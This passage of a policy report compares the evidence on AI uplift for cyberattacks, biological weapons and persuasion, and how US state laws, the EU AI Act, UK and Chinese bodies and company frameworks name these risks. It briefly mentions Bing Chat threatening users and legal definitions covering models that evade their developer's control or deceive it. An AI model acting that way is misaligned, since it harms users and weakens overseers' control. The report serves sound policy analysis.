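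Researchers disagree on how many biological incidents have occurred. *From pandemics to preparedness* counts 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, while *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* counts 123 events involving biological agents between 1990 and 2020. These figures imply yearly rates that differ by a factor of six. This may be partly because some lists include hoaxes and threats.

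This makes a moderate effect of AI nearly impossible to see in the record. If the rate was exactly one incident a year before chatbots, and AI then doubled it, researchers would need about 12 years of new records for an 80% chance of detecting the change. For fatal attacks, where the rate is one in 43 years, they would need about 500 years.

Cyber investigators have far more cases to study, including the 832 banned accounts that Anthropic examined. But these cases help only with the kinds of attack that happen often. An AI-assisted attack that shut down a country's power grid could be as rare as a deliberate epidemic, with just as few past cases to study. Jackson and colleagues point out that company safety thresholds tend to focus on such unlikely, severe attacks and may overlook gradual changes in common ones. Some of the available cyber evidence is therefore about attacks that the thresholds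 don't focus on.

Persuasion attempts are common, but that hasn't produced clear evidence of harm. People and governments try to influence opinion every day, often with AI, yet no public case establishes harm that would not have happened without AI. A voter whose mind a chatbot has changed may not notice anything worth reporting, unlike a hospital whose files criminals have locked.

### Whether researchers can test the harmful act

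Only biology needs a proxy task, because researchers can safely test the act itself in the other two fields.

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, found it difficult to choose a task, as they report in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Their most important requirement is safety, which means that the task must use nothing hazardous and that no likely mistake by a beginner may produce anything hazardous. They also want the task to represent what an attacker would do. These requirements conflict because the more closely a task resembles making a weapon, the more dangerous it is when somebody succeeds.

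They settled on having harmless bacteria produce a protein. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried it, half with ChatGPT and the internet and half with the internet alone. On the first attempt three of the five with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the other five. With so few people that could easily be chance, and experts helped anyone who got stuck. (The paper also reports that three of the internet-only group had succeeded after a second attempt, although its own account adds up to two.)

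The equipment also mattered. When the team tried an earlier version of ChatGPT, its instructions often included pressing a red button on machines that had none. A trial in a well-equipped laboratory may therefore poorly predict what someone could do with the equipment they managed to buy.

Direct testing has limits in the other fields as well. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. One, working on a cyber study, worried that its practice environment might not be realistic enough for the uplift result to be meaningful. Another pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to a harm doesn't rule out uplift on others. In every field, the people of most interest are actual attackers, who aren't available as volunteers.

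Ethical limits on deceiving people restrict the evidence on persuasion. Researchers can pay people to argue with a chatbot, but a secret experiment on Reddit caused a scandal, and nobody could ethically try to swing a real election to find out whether it is possible.

### What an adequate trial would cost

Proxy tasks in a laboratory are also slow and expensive. How much this matters depends on how many people a trial needs. The standard formula for comparing two success rates, given in *Statistical primer*, can be written as

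$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in each group, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates without and with AI, and $\bar p$ is their average. 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance, and 0.84 to 80% statistical power. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* applies the formula to ankle surgery, where distinguishing a 5% rate of repeat operations from a 10% rate requires 433 patients per group.

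In the Active Site trial, 6.6% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks. Detecting a doubling to 13.2% would take about 320 people per group, four times as many as the trial had. The required group size rises quickly as success becomes rarer. Detecting a doubling from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 people per group, and from 0.1% to 0.2% about 23,500.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI. This works well if AI has a dramatic effect, because detecting a rise in the completion rate from 1% to 20% takes only about 40 people per group. For detecting a moderate effect, it is close to the worst choice. They avoid this problem by arguing that uplift studies should record in detail where people fail rather than aim for statistical power. Those records can help show *how* a model helps, but a study with too few people can't establish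 whether it helps much.

Opinions need a different formula, because the outcome is an average and not a success rate:

$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 30 points and a shift $\Delta$ of 2 points, this gives 3,500 people per group, as in the earlier persuasion example. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* notes that halving the effect quadruples the sample, so a 1-point shift would need about 14,000 people per group.

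A persuasion experiment can therefore cost far less than the laboratory trial even if it needs eleven times as many people. The table compares rough totals for both groups combined. It also includes a cyber test with enough runs to distinguish a model that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 60%.

| Study | Size | Time for each | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial, success doubling from 6.6% | 640 people | 156 hours over eight weeks | $8 million |
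| Survey experiment, 2-point shift | 7,000 people | about 15 minutes | $17,000 |
| Cyber range, 30% against 60% | 84 runs | hours of machine time | $7,000 |

The laboratory estimate scales up the $1.9 million that Active Site spent on 153 people, though a larger trial would probably cost less per person. The survey estimate uses the $2.39 that Chen and colleagues paid per conversation, and the cyber estimate uses the $85 cost of running The Last Ones once with Claude Opus 4.5. Neither figure includes staff or the cost of building the range. Participants' time is a fairer comparison, at about 100,000 hours in the laboratory and less than 2,000 for the survey.

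The tests in the cyber row cost so little because they involve no human participants. A cyber uplift trial would have to recruit hackers, which would eliminate most of the savings. This is probably one reason researchers have run so few of these trials.

No biological trial has enrolled close to 640 people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies, including ones with 8, 10, 57 and 100 people and one with 15 small teams.

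### How close the measure is to the harm

When a model steals a database on a cyber range, researchers are measuring something very close to the harm itself. In a real attack, investigators can count the stolen records. It is harder to establish how much the theft hurts the victims, but it is clearly bad for them.

Biology trials also have clear measures, and machines did much of the measuring in the Active Site trial. But growing harmless cells is far from causing an epidemic. The thresholds for success were also partly a matter of judgement. After the trial had finished, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. They didn't yet know who was in which group, so they couldn't have favoured either side, but the published success rate depends on the threshold they chose.

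Benchmarks are an even less direct measure of harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) compares them to a law school admission test, which a model can do well on without being able to practise law.

Persuasion has a simple measure, a rating from 0 to 100, but the rating doesn't distinguish honest argument from deception, so people who agree on the size of an effect can still disagree on whether it is harmful. The rating is also only indirect evidence of how people will vote.

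Casper and colleagues argue that differences like these bias the whole body of evidence, because researchers study what they can measure. They give the example of prejudice in language models, where openly hostile statements about a group are easy to find and train away, but subtler associations persist and get less attention. Something similar may have happened with persuasion. Researchers have often measured how a single conversation with a chatbot changes people's opinions, but they know much less about the effect of using the same chatbot for years.

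### Who holds the data and may publish it

Several parties can publish evidence about an AI-assisted cyberattack. The AI provider has the conversations, the victim has the damaged machines, and a security firm may have studied both. Security firms also win customers by publishing what they find. In biology, governments hold and classify much of the relevant information. For persuasion, social media companies know who saw a message, universities know how people answered a survey, and hardly anyone has both kinds of data for the same people.

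Companies are selective about what they disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what caused them.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies disclose to investors. The companies' filings covered fewer than half of the incidents of discrimination and privacy violation, and almost none of the harms to social systems, which were about as common. The proposed explanation is that companies disclose a harm when somebody can make them pay for it. It would presumably be hard to make a company pay for damage to an election. However, filings exist to warn investors, so they are only weak evidence about what companies would tell the public. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both publish reports on influence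 operations.

News reports can fill some of the gaps, but journalists choose their subjects too. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites an OECD study of AI incidents in the media, in which coverage varied a lot between themes and over time. A rise in reported cases may therefore partly reflect growing interest.

Some true information is dangerous to publish because it could help someone cause harm. Researchers call this an *information hazard*. For example, a detailed account of the mistakes novices made in a biology trial, and the advice that helped them recover, could help a malicious reader. Cyber researchers face the same problem when they find a flaw in widely used software, but they can usually publish once the maker has fixed it. The human body can't be patched like software, so a biological hazard may last for decades.

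Three kinds of control affect what reaches the public:

- *Research ethics.* A review board checks that a study treats its participants acceptably and that they have agreed to take part. Boards approved both the Los Alamos and the Active Site trials. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that American studies without federal funding may not need this approval, but they recommend getting it anyway.
- *Biosafety.* These rules apply before there is anything to publish, because they limit which organisms people may handle and where. Active Site's participants had to complete safety training and worked in a laboratory at biosafety level 2, the second lowest of four levels. Results that would require beginners to handle deadly viruses will never exist.
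- *Security review.* Active Site had an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the risks of publishing the trial and then authorised it. Two of the funders, including the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, each had a seat on that board. Nothing suggests that they held anything back, but it would be better if funders had no say in whether results appear.

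Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews, nine had been published and four were under review. The researchers didn't expect the other three to be published, for commercial or security reasons. These counts don't reliably show what share of studies goes unpublished, because 37 of the 53 people approached didn't take part and only one participant worked at an AI company. It is also unclear whether the missing studies would make uplift look larger or smaller overall. Security concerns would tend to keep large effects unpublished, while a company might prefer to withhold either large or small ones.

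Some of the secrecy is unnecessary, because details such as sample sizes and confidence intervals wouldn't help a terrorist. One interviewee complained that the reports developers publish with their models often don't say whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a whole project. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, developers would state which effects an uplift trial had the statistical power to detect and which it didn't.

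More openness would not settle every case. Anthropic had the conversations behind its five biological cases and still could not tell whether the scientists meant harm.

### How fast researchers can repeat a study

When a new model comes out, researchers can run it on a benchmark or cyber range within days. A survey experiment takes a little longer because they have to recruit new people, and checking whether the effect lasts adds months. A laboratory trial also needs new volunteers, because someone who has spent eight weeks learning to grow cells is no longer a novice, and each new volunteer needs another eight weeks.

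The models can also change during a trial. Active Site gave participants GPT-5 partway through and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. Everyone in the AI group got them at the same time, so the comparison with the internet-only group was still fair, but the result applies to a changing set of models rather than any single model. Unannounced changes are worse. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that a model had started refusing requests it used to accept, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Developers could solve this by keeping fixed versions available to researchers.

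The comparison group is changing too. Search engines now include AI answers, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that participants might use a chatbot at home. Active Site banned study outside its sessions, but four of the 76 people in the internet-only group admitted to occasional AI use. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. AI use in comparison groups may get harder to prevent, and a group without AI will become less representative of ordinary internet users.

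Researchers who compare each new model with the previous one can miss a large total change. If each of five successive models made people 20% more successful than the one before, people would end up about 2.5 times as successful, but no single comparison would look alarming. Jackson and colleagues find this weakness in most company safety frameworks, which compare new models with existing AI rather than with people working without AI.

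Users also get better at using AI with practice. An interviewee from an AI company thought that a complete beginner might show little uplift now and much more after six months of practice, even on the same questions. A null result can therefore go out of date even if models don't improve.

The Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to ask whether the evidence they are waiting for is likely to arrive in time. Evidence on cyber capability usually can. In biology, the Active Site trial ended in August 2025, but its results came out the following February, after developers had released newer models. Evidence on how AI persuasion affects elections can only be collected when an election is held.

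### Which gaps money could close

Some evidence is missing only because nobody has paid to collect it or given outsiders access to it, but other evidence will stay missing regardless of funding.

| Gap | What would help | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Biology trials are too small | about $8 million and 640 volunteers | results for the dangerous task itself |
| Few cyber trials include human attackers | paying beginners and professionals to take part | real criminals |
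| Companies keep records and studies private | secure access for independent researchers | attacks with models that nobody monitors |
| Biology trials go out of date | a standing team that runs a new trial every year | results on the day a model comes out |
| Mass-casualty biological attacks are extremely rare | nothing acceptable | a record long enough to show a change |
| Testing a real biological weapon is forbidden | nothing acceptable | any direct measurement |
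| Ballots are secret | large experiments that ask people how they voted | proof of how they voted |

Eight million dollars is a lot for a non-profit but very little for a leading AI company, so the trials are small by choice. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested that sharing tasks would make it cheaper to run trials more often. One also recommended using staggered product releases. If a company gives a new model to some users before others for reasons unrelated to who they are, researchers can compare the two groups at little cost. This could work for everyday persuasion but not for biological attacks, which hardly any users in either group would attempt.

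Researchers can't use closed data mainly because they lack permission, rather than money. Casper and colleagues list 15 policy goals that would produce more evidence, and they argue that governments shouldn't postpone transparency rules because the evidence is too weak. Their argument strongly supports those rules, since secrecy is part of the reason the evidence is weak, but it gives much weaker support for restricting what a model may do.

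For the rare events, researchers can only estimate the risk in parts. The Federation of American Scientists uses a standard formula from national security in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. A similar estimate for biological attacks might be

$$\text{expected deaths}=\text{attempts per year}\times\text{chance of success}\times\text{deaths per success}$$

Suppose experts could be wrong by a factor of three, in either direction, about each of three quantities: how many people will try to start an epidemic, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and how many people would die if one did. If all three errors went the same way, the combined estimate would be 27 times too high or too low. Uplift trials provide information about the chance of success. Even if they measured it perfectly, the estimate could still be wrong by a factor of nine, because no trial can measure the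 other two quantities.

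## The risks that laws and official bodies name

Nobody can reliably estimate how many people AI-assisted biological attacks will kill, but governments have acted without an estimate. Laws on AI rarely declare a risk proven, and they don't need to. A building code can similarly require fire escapes in a building that has never burned down.

Here, a risk is *treated as established* if it triggers a legal duty or official testing without further proof that the harm has occurred. Ministers' speeches about the danger and company policies don't count, but company policies still matter because some laws require developers to write and follow a safety policy.

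California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, describes the risks of advanced AI cautiously. In the text reproduced by AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature finds that "there is concern" that advanced AI "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", and gives hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. The law's duties still apply to every large developer, whether or not its models have hurt anyone.

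A risk that an AI law leaves out may still be covered by other laws. Hacking and making biological weapons were crimes long before chatbots existed, and many American states restrict deepfakes of election candidates. The texts below matter because they give AI developers, official testers or DNA suppliers additional tasks.

### The American testing centre

In June 2025 the United States turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre tests AI for national security dangers and concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

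The same phrase was still on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page in November 2026. By then, the government had renamed the centre and changed "AI" to "SI" (super intelligence) throughout its list of tasks.

"Demonstrable" could mean that testers can demonstrate a dangerous ability, or that the harm has already occurred. Only the first meaning fits all three examples, because nobody has publicly reported a completed AI-enabled biological attack. The department cites no evidence for any of the three, and the phrase "such as" lets the centre add other risks.

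Influence comes up only in a separate task, to assess "malign foreign influence arising from use of adversaries' SI systems". This seems mainly to concern Americans using a foreign model, for example a Chinese chatbot that slants its answers. It doesn't obviously cover a Russian operator who writes propaganda with ChatGPT, an American system, although OpenAI has reported several such cases.

Cyber and biological risks trigger official testing in the United States, but a company can decline to take part because the centre's agreements with developers are voluntary.

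President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to give the government safety test results for their most powerful models. It defined the models of concern by three dangers: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control. Persuasion wasn't among them, although the order called for guidance on labelling AI-generated content.

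The order also set a reporting threshold for biological models that was a thousand times lower than the one for general models. Until the government set permanent criteria, the reporting duty applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than $10^{23}$ computing operations, and to general models trained with more than $10^{26}$. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

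### Rules on ordering synthetic DNA

The 2023 order is no longer in force, but part of it survives in a different form. Laboratories routinely buy custom-made DNA, and the order told officials to encourage suppliers to check what customers request. The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024) presented these checks as a way to help "manage the risks of AI".

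In May 2025 the Trump administration ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, reports in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, check orders with screening software that NIST has approved, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The machines must block any job that an approved screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible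 for new funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against their institution.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, presents the new US rules on synthetic DNA as a response to growing worry that AI will make dangerous pathogens easier to produce. The 2024 framework had already made screening a condition of federal research funding, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, so the summary isn't quite right to call the checks voluntary until now. The main changes are that NIST will test the screening, which suppliers previously vouched for themselves, and that the penalties are now clear.

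The policy covers only research with federal funding, so a private laboratory or an individual can still buy from a supplier that checks nothing. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University also objects that the rules apply only to new machines, not the many already in use, and that scientists have other ways to alter DNA. NIST also has no guaranteed money for its new work.

In June 2026, a large group of scientists, security experts and technology executives asked in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) for a law that would impose duties on all DNA suppliers and makers of DNA machines, but not on AI companies. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Both houses of Congress have bills that would impose these duties, but neither had passed by mid-November.

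These rules apply to an order whether or not AI was involved. They would make sense even if AI gave no uplift, since the threat predates chatbots. The 2024 framework shows that officials were worried about AI, but the checks don't depend on any finding about what AI can do.

### Three state laws with nearly the same definition

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, which are models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The laws place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. All three depend on the term *catastrophic risk*, which California's SB 53 defines in two steps.

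There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
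- evade the control of its developer or user.

The condition about human oversight excludes most recorded cyber misuse, because in nearly every published case a criminal or a spy used AI as a tool. The table applies the definition to several kinds of harm, assuming in each case that the damage was large enough to count.

| What the AI did | Does it fit the definition? |
|---|---|
| Gave expert-level help to someone who released a dangerous virus | yes |
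| Broke into a company during a test, with nobody directing it | yes |
| Ran a fraud by itself | yes, as theft by false pretense |
| Did most of the work in a hacking campaign, while people approved the main steps | probably not |
| Wrote ransomware that a criminal then used | no |
| Persuaded enough voters to change the result of an election | no |

The fourth row describes the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. A lawyer could argue that a few minutes of review wasn't "meaningful", but no court seems to have decided the point. The biological clause has no such condition and covers a model that helps a person. On this reading, an attacker who used AI to cause a billion dollars of damage would fit the definition if the weapon was biological, but usually wouldn't if it was a computer program.

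The definition doesn't mention persuasion. It covers deception if an AI uses it to steal money by itself, but winning votes is neither a listed crime nor an injury to people or property. A chatbot swinging an election would therefore fall outside the definition, even if the evidence for it were conclusive.

SB 53's definition excludes the risk from information that is already publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude). This resembles the comparison with an internet-only group in an uplift trial, but it covers only information. A model might give a novice only what is already online and still help a lot by finding the right page and explaining what went wrong in the laboratory. The law doesn't specify how to treat such help, or how much a model must add before its contribution is "material".

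#### What the laws require

Large developers in California must publish a safety framework and follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

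Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law because it doesn't require developers to reduce the risk. This is only partly fair, because a developer must explain how it will reduce the risk and then do what it promised. However, the developer chooses the measures itself and could choose weak ones.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury caused by the theft of a model or loss of control over it, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The theft of Mexican taxpayer records with Claude's help would probably not have been reportable, since a person directed it. The law will therefore produce little new evidence about everyday cyber misuse, and researchers will still depend on what companies decide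 to publish.

New York's RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The governor signed that version in December 2025, and amendments the following spring adopted California's term and its threshold of more than 50 people. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the amended definition as the same as California's.

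The laws' definitions of catastrophic risk are not quite identical. As *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* summarizes the New York law, a model that evades control counts only if it does so in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This condition is circular because it is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, but it does not affect how the law treats cyberattacks, biological weapons or persuasion.

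Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its definition as "virtually identical" to those in the California and New York laws. Like New York's law, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It goes further than California's by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report. The New York and Illinois laws generally give developers 72 hours to report an incident.

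#### The evidence California cited

California's legislators cited as evidence testimony at their own hearings and the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which the governor had commissioned. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes the report's finding that evidence had grown for concerns that models contribute to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from novices and that people could lose control of AI.

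The governor signed the law in September 2025, before some of the best evidence on cyber and biological misuse came out. Anthropic described GTG-1002 that November, and Active Site published its laboratory trial in February 2026.

New York amended its law after both had appeared, and Illinois passed its law later. Their definitions stayed close to California's. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has no opening findings, unlike California's law.

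California will review new evidence every year from 2027, but only to recommend changes to its definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". The law doesn't require the review to reassess the list of risks. Under the engrossed Illinois bill, a yearly report due from 2029 can recommend any change to the law, so it would be a more natural place to propose adding persuasion or removing the condition about human oversight.

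### The European Union

The European Union deals with persuasion in two ways. One is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists the Code's four systemic risks as cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

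The Code defines harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or of people who make important decisions. It places particular emphasis on long conversations and on influence that people can't reasonably detect. The quiet persuasion in Kalla's experiment fits this description quite closely, though the Code came out more than a year earlier.

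Developers who sign the Code must assess all four risks for their most capable models and keep each one at an acceptable level. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks even if they don't sign. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws, so the Act can also cover smaller models.

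The Code contains no claim that the evidence for the four risks is equally good. Its signatories accept the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data are too poor or scarce for a complete assessment. They have to examine harmful manipulation even if no one has proved that it has changed an election.

The other way is an outright ban. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative uses of AI. Four conditions must all hold:

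1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. It materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person takes a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The ban applies even if the company causes the distortion without intending to. A related ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation.

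An openly partisan chatbot that gives voters accurate facts would probably be legal under Article 5, even if it moved their opinions by 10 points, because it isn't deceiving anyone. One that invented facts might meet the first condition, but a regulator would still have to establish the other three. The third requires showing what would have happened otherwise, which researchers find very hard to do for persuasion outside an experiment. The fourth is easier to meet because likely harm is enough.

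The Code requires a developer to study manipulation before anything has gone wrong, whereas the ban in Article 5 applies to a particular system. To apply the ban, somebody has to show what that system does to people.

The AI Act also classes AI systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk. Once the rules for such systems apply, their makers will have to manage risks and arrange human oversight, among other things. The rules exclude tools that only help with a campaign's organisation or logistics and whose output voters do not see.

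### The United Kingdom and China

Britain relies on official testing instead of a law for frontier models. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the cyber ranges described earlier and tests models for chemical and biological dangers. In February 2025, the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and said the institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

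Persuasion was missing from the short list in the official announcement, but it is one of AISI's largest bodies of research. AISI researchers helped run the largest British persuasion experiments and the later comparison with elite debaters. However, the institute has no legal power to make a developer submit a model, or to stop a release because of what it finds.

Biology has its own institution, the new AI Biosecurity Lab, which aims to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines and to make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times reports that the government is contributing £100 million and that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million.

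Those amounts are a poor measure of how seriously Britain takes the weapons risk, because part of the money is for medical research. The companies could also pay two-thirds of the cost of a laboratory that examines the dangers of their own technology. That makes it important who decides what the lab tests and publishes, though it doesn't show that the lab will be lenient.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first published in September 2024, has the broadest list of risks. According to Chin, it separates risks within AI systems from risks in how people use them, and divides the second group into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. The framework covers automated cyberattacks and the danger that AI will help non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

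The framework's cognitive risks include fake news, social media bots and "cognitive warfare", by which the committee means attempts to interfere in another country's politics or social order. This is much broader than harmful manipulation in the European Code, because it can cover a message that deceives nobody. The framework recommends precautions to developers and users but is not binding. Like the American testing centre, it lists risks without giving the evidence for each one.

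### Company frameworks

Governments rely heavily on developers' own safety frameworks. California requires large companies to publish one, and the European Code requires something similar. In its framework, a developer sets capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards) and describes how it will test for them.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked risks in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI rated each model from low to critical in each category, and would release it only if every rating was medium or below with safeguards in place. When the company assessed GPT-4o in August 2024, persuasion was the only category rated above low. The model barely reached medium, because some of the political text it wrote was more persuasive than text written by people, although the human-written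 text was at least as persuasive overall.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework's tracked categories in April 2025, leaving biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It decided to handle persuasion through other measures, including investigations of influence operations and limits on using its products for political campaigning. The threat reports on Russian and Chinese campaigns come from those investigations. But under the April 2025 framework, no level of persuasive ability would by itself require extra safeguards before a release.

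OpenAI's remaining thresholds are demanding. To reach the "high" level in biology, a model must give novices meaningful help beyond what they could do with the tools available in 2021. This threshold concerns uplift, and its baseline is fixed so that each model isn't compared only with the one before. One way to reach the "high" level in cyber is to automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, which OpenAI can test without human volunteers.

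In practice, OpenAI's safeguards apply before there is proof of danger, much as a legal duty would. In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT Agent as "high" in biology and applied safeguards, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind took the opposite step on persuasion by adding harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, resulting in severe harm. The framework already covered cyberattacks and CBRN weapons.

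Chin notes that the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's safety body, lists CBRN weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour among the risks its members agree on. Manipulation isn't on that list, so Google DeepMind went beyond the industry's agreed minimum by adding it to its own.

The difference between the two companies is smaller in Europe. OpenAI and Google both signed the Code of Practice, so OpenAI still has to assess harmful manipulation for the models the Code covers. California doesn't require this, because its law covers only what it defines as catastrophic risk.

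In the table below, "yes" means a text or body covers the risk. The last column shows whether anyone has to act on the risk.

| Text or body | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Persuasion | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked January 2025) | yes | yes | guidance on labelling AI content only | developers had to report safety tests |
| US testing centre at NIST | yes | yes | only foreign influence through adversaries' AI | official testing, voluntary for developers |
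| US synthetic DNA policy, November 2026 | no | yes | no | federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | only without meaningful human oversight | yes | no | developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents; Illinois adds audits |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | yes | yes | yes | signatories must assess and reduce the risk |
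| EU AI Act, Article 5 | no | no | only harmful manipulative or deceptive techniques | ban |
| UK AI Security Institute | yes | yes | yes, through experiments | official testing and research, voluntary for developers |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | no | yes | no | official research |
| Chinese governance framework, 2024 | yes | yes | yes | recommendations |
| OpenAI framework, April 2025 | yes | yes | no, dropped from the previous version | company safeguards above a threshold |
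| Google DeepMind framework, September 2025 | yes | yes | yes, newly added | company safeguards above a threshold |

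## Whether evidence explains which risks are regulated

The laws on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois do not follow the strength of the evidence, which is best for cyberattacks, followed by persuasion and then biological weapons. The laws cover biological weapons even when a person is using the model, but they exclude most cyberattacks that a person directs and do not cover persuasion.

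Public evidence of capability, uplift and counterfactual harm is no better for biological weapons than for persuasion, and public evidence of attempted misuse is clearly worse. So whichever kind of evidence is used, something else must explain why these laws name biological weapons and omit persuasion.

Cyberattacks fit the explanation better, because the evidence is good and most official lists include them. But three risks are a weak test, because there are only six ways to rank them. A ranking by evidence would match a ranking by regulation one time in six even if the two were unrelated.

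*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) used the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report to sort AI risks into two groups by the strength of the evidence. It found clear evidence of harm from scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable answers and privacy violations. It described the evidence as "unclear but growing" for hacking, biological attacks, loss of control and large effects on jobs.

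Three months later, California enacted SB 53, which covers hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, all from the group with weaker evidence. The law covers almost nothing from the group with stronger evidence except very large frauds that an AI commits by itself.

This is more reasonable than it looks, because fraud and child abuse images were already illegal. Legislators may have wanted a law on frontier models to deal with dangers that older laws handle badly. That could explain why they left out scams, but not why they left out persuasion, which few older laws restrict. Bommasani and colleagues mention the manipulation of public opinion as a malicious use of AI but put it in neither group.

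### Whether the rules on cyberattacks followed the evidence

A rule can't be a response to evidence that appeared after it, so dates are another way to test the idea.

| Date | Official action | Evidence that became public |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US executive order covers cyberattacks and CBRN weapons | — |
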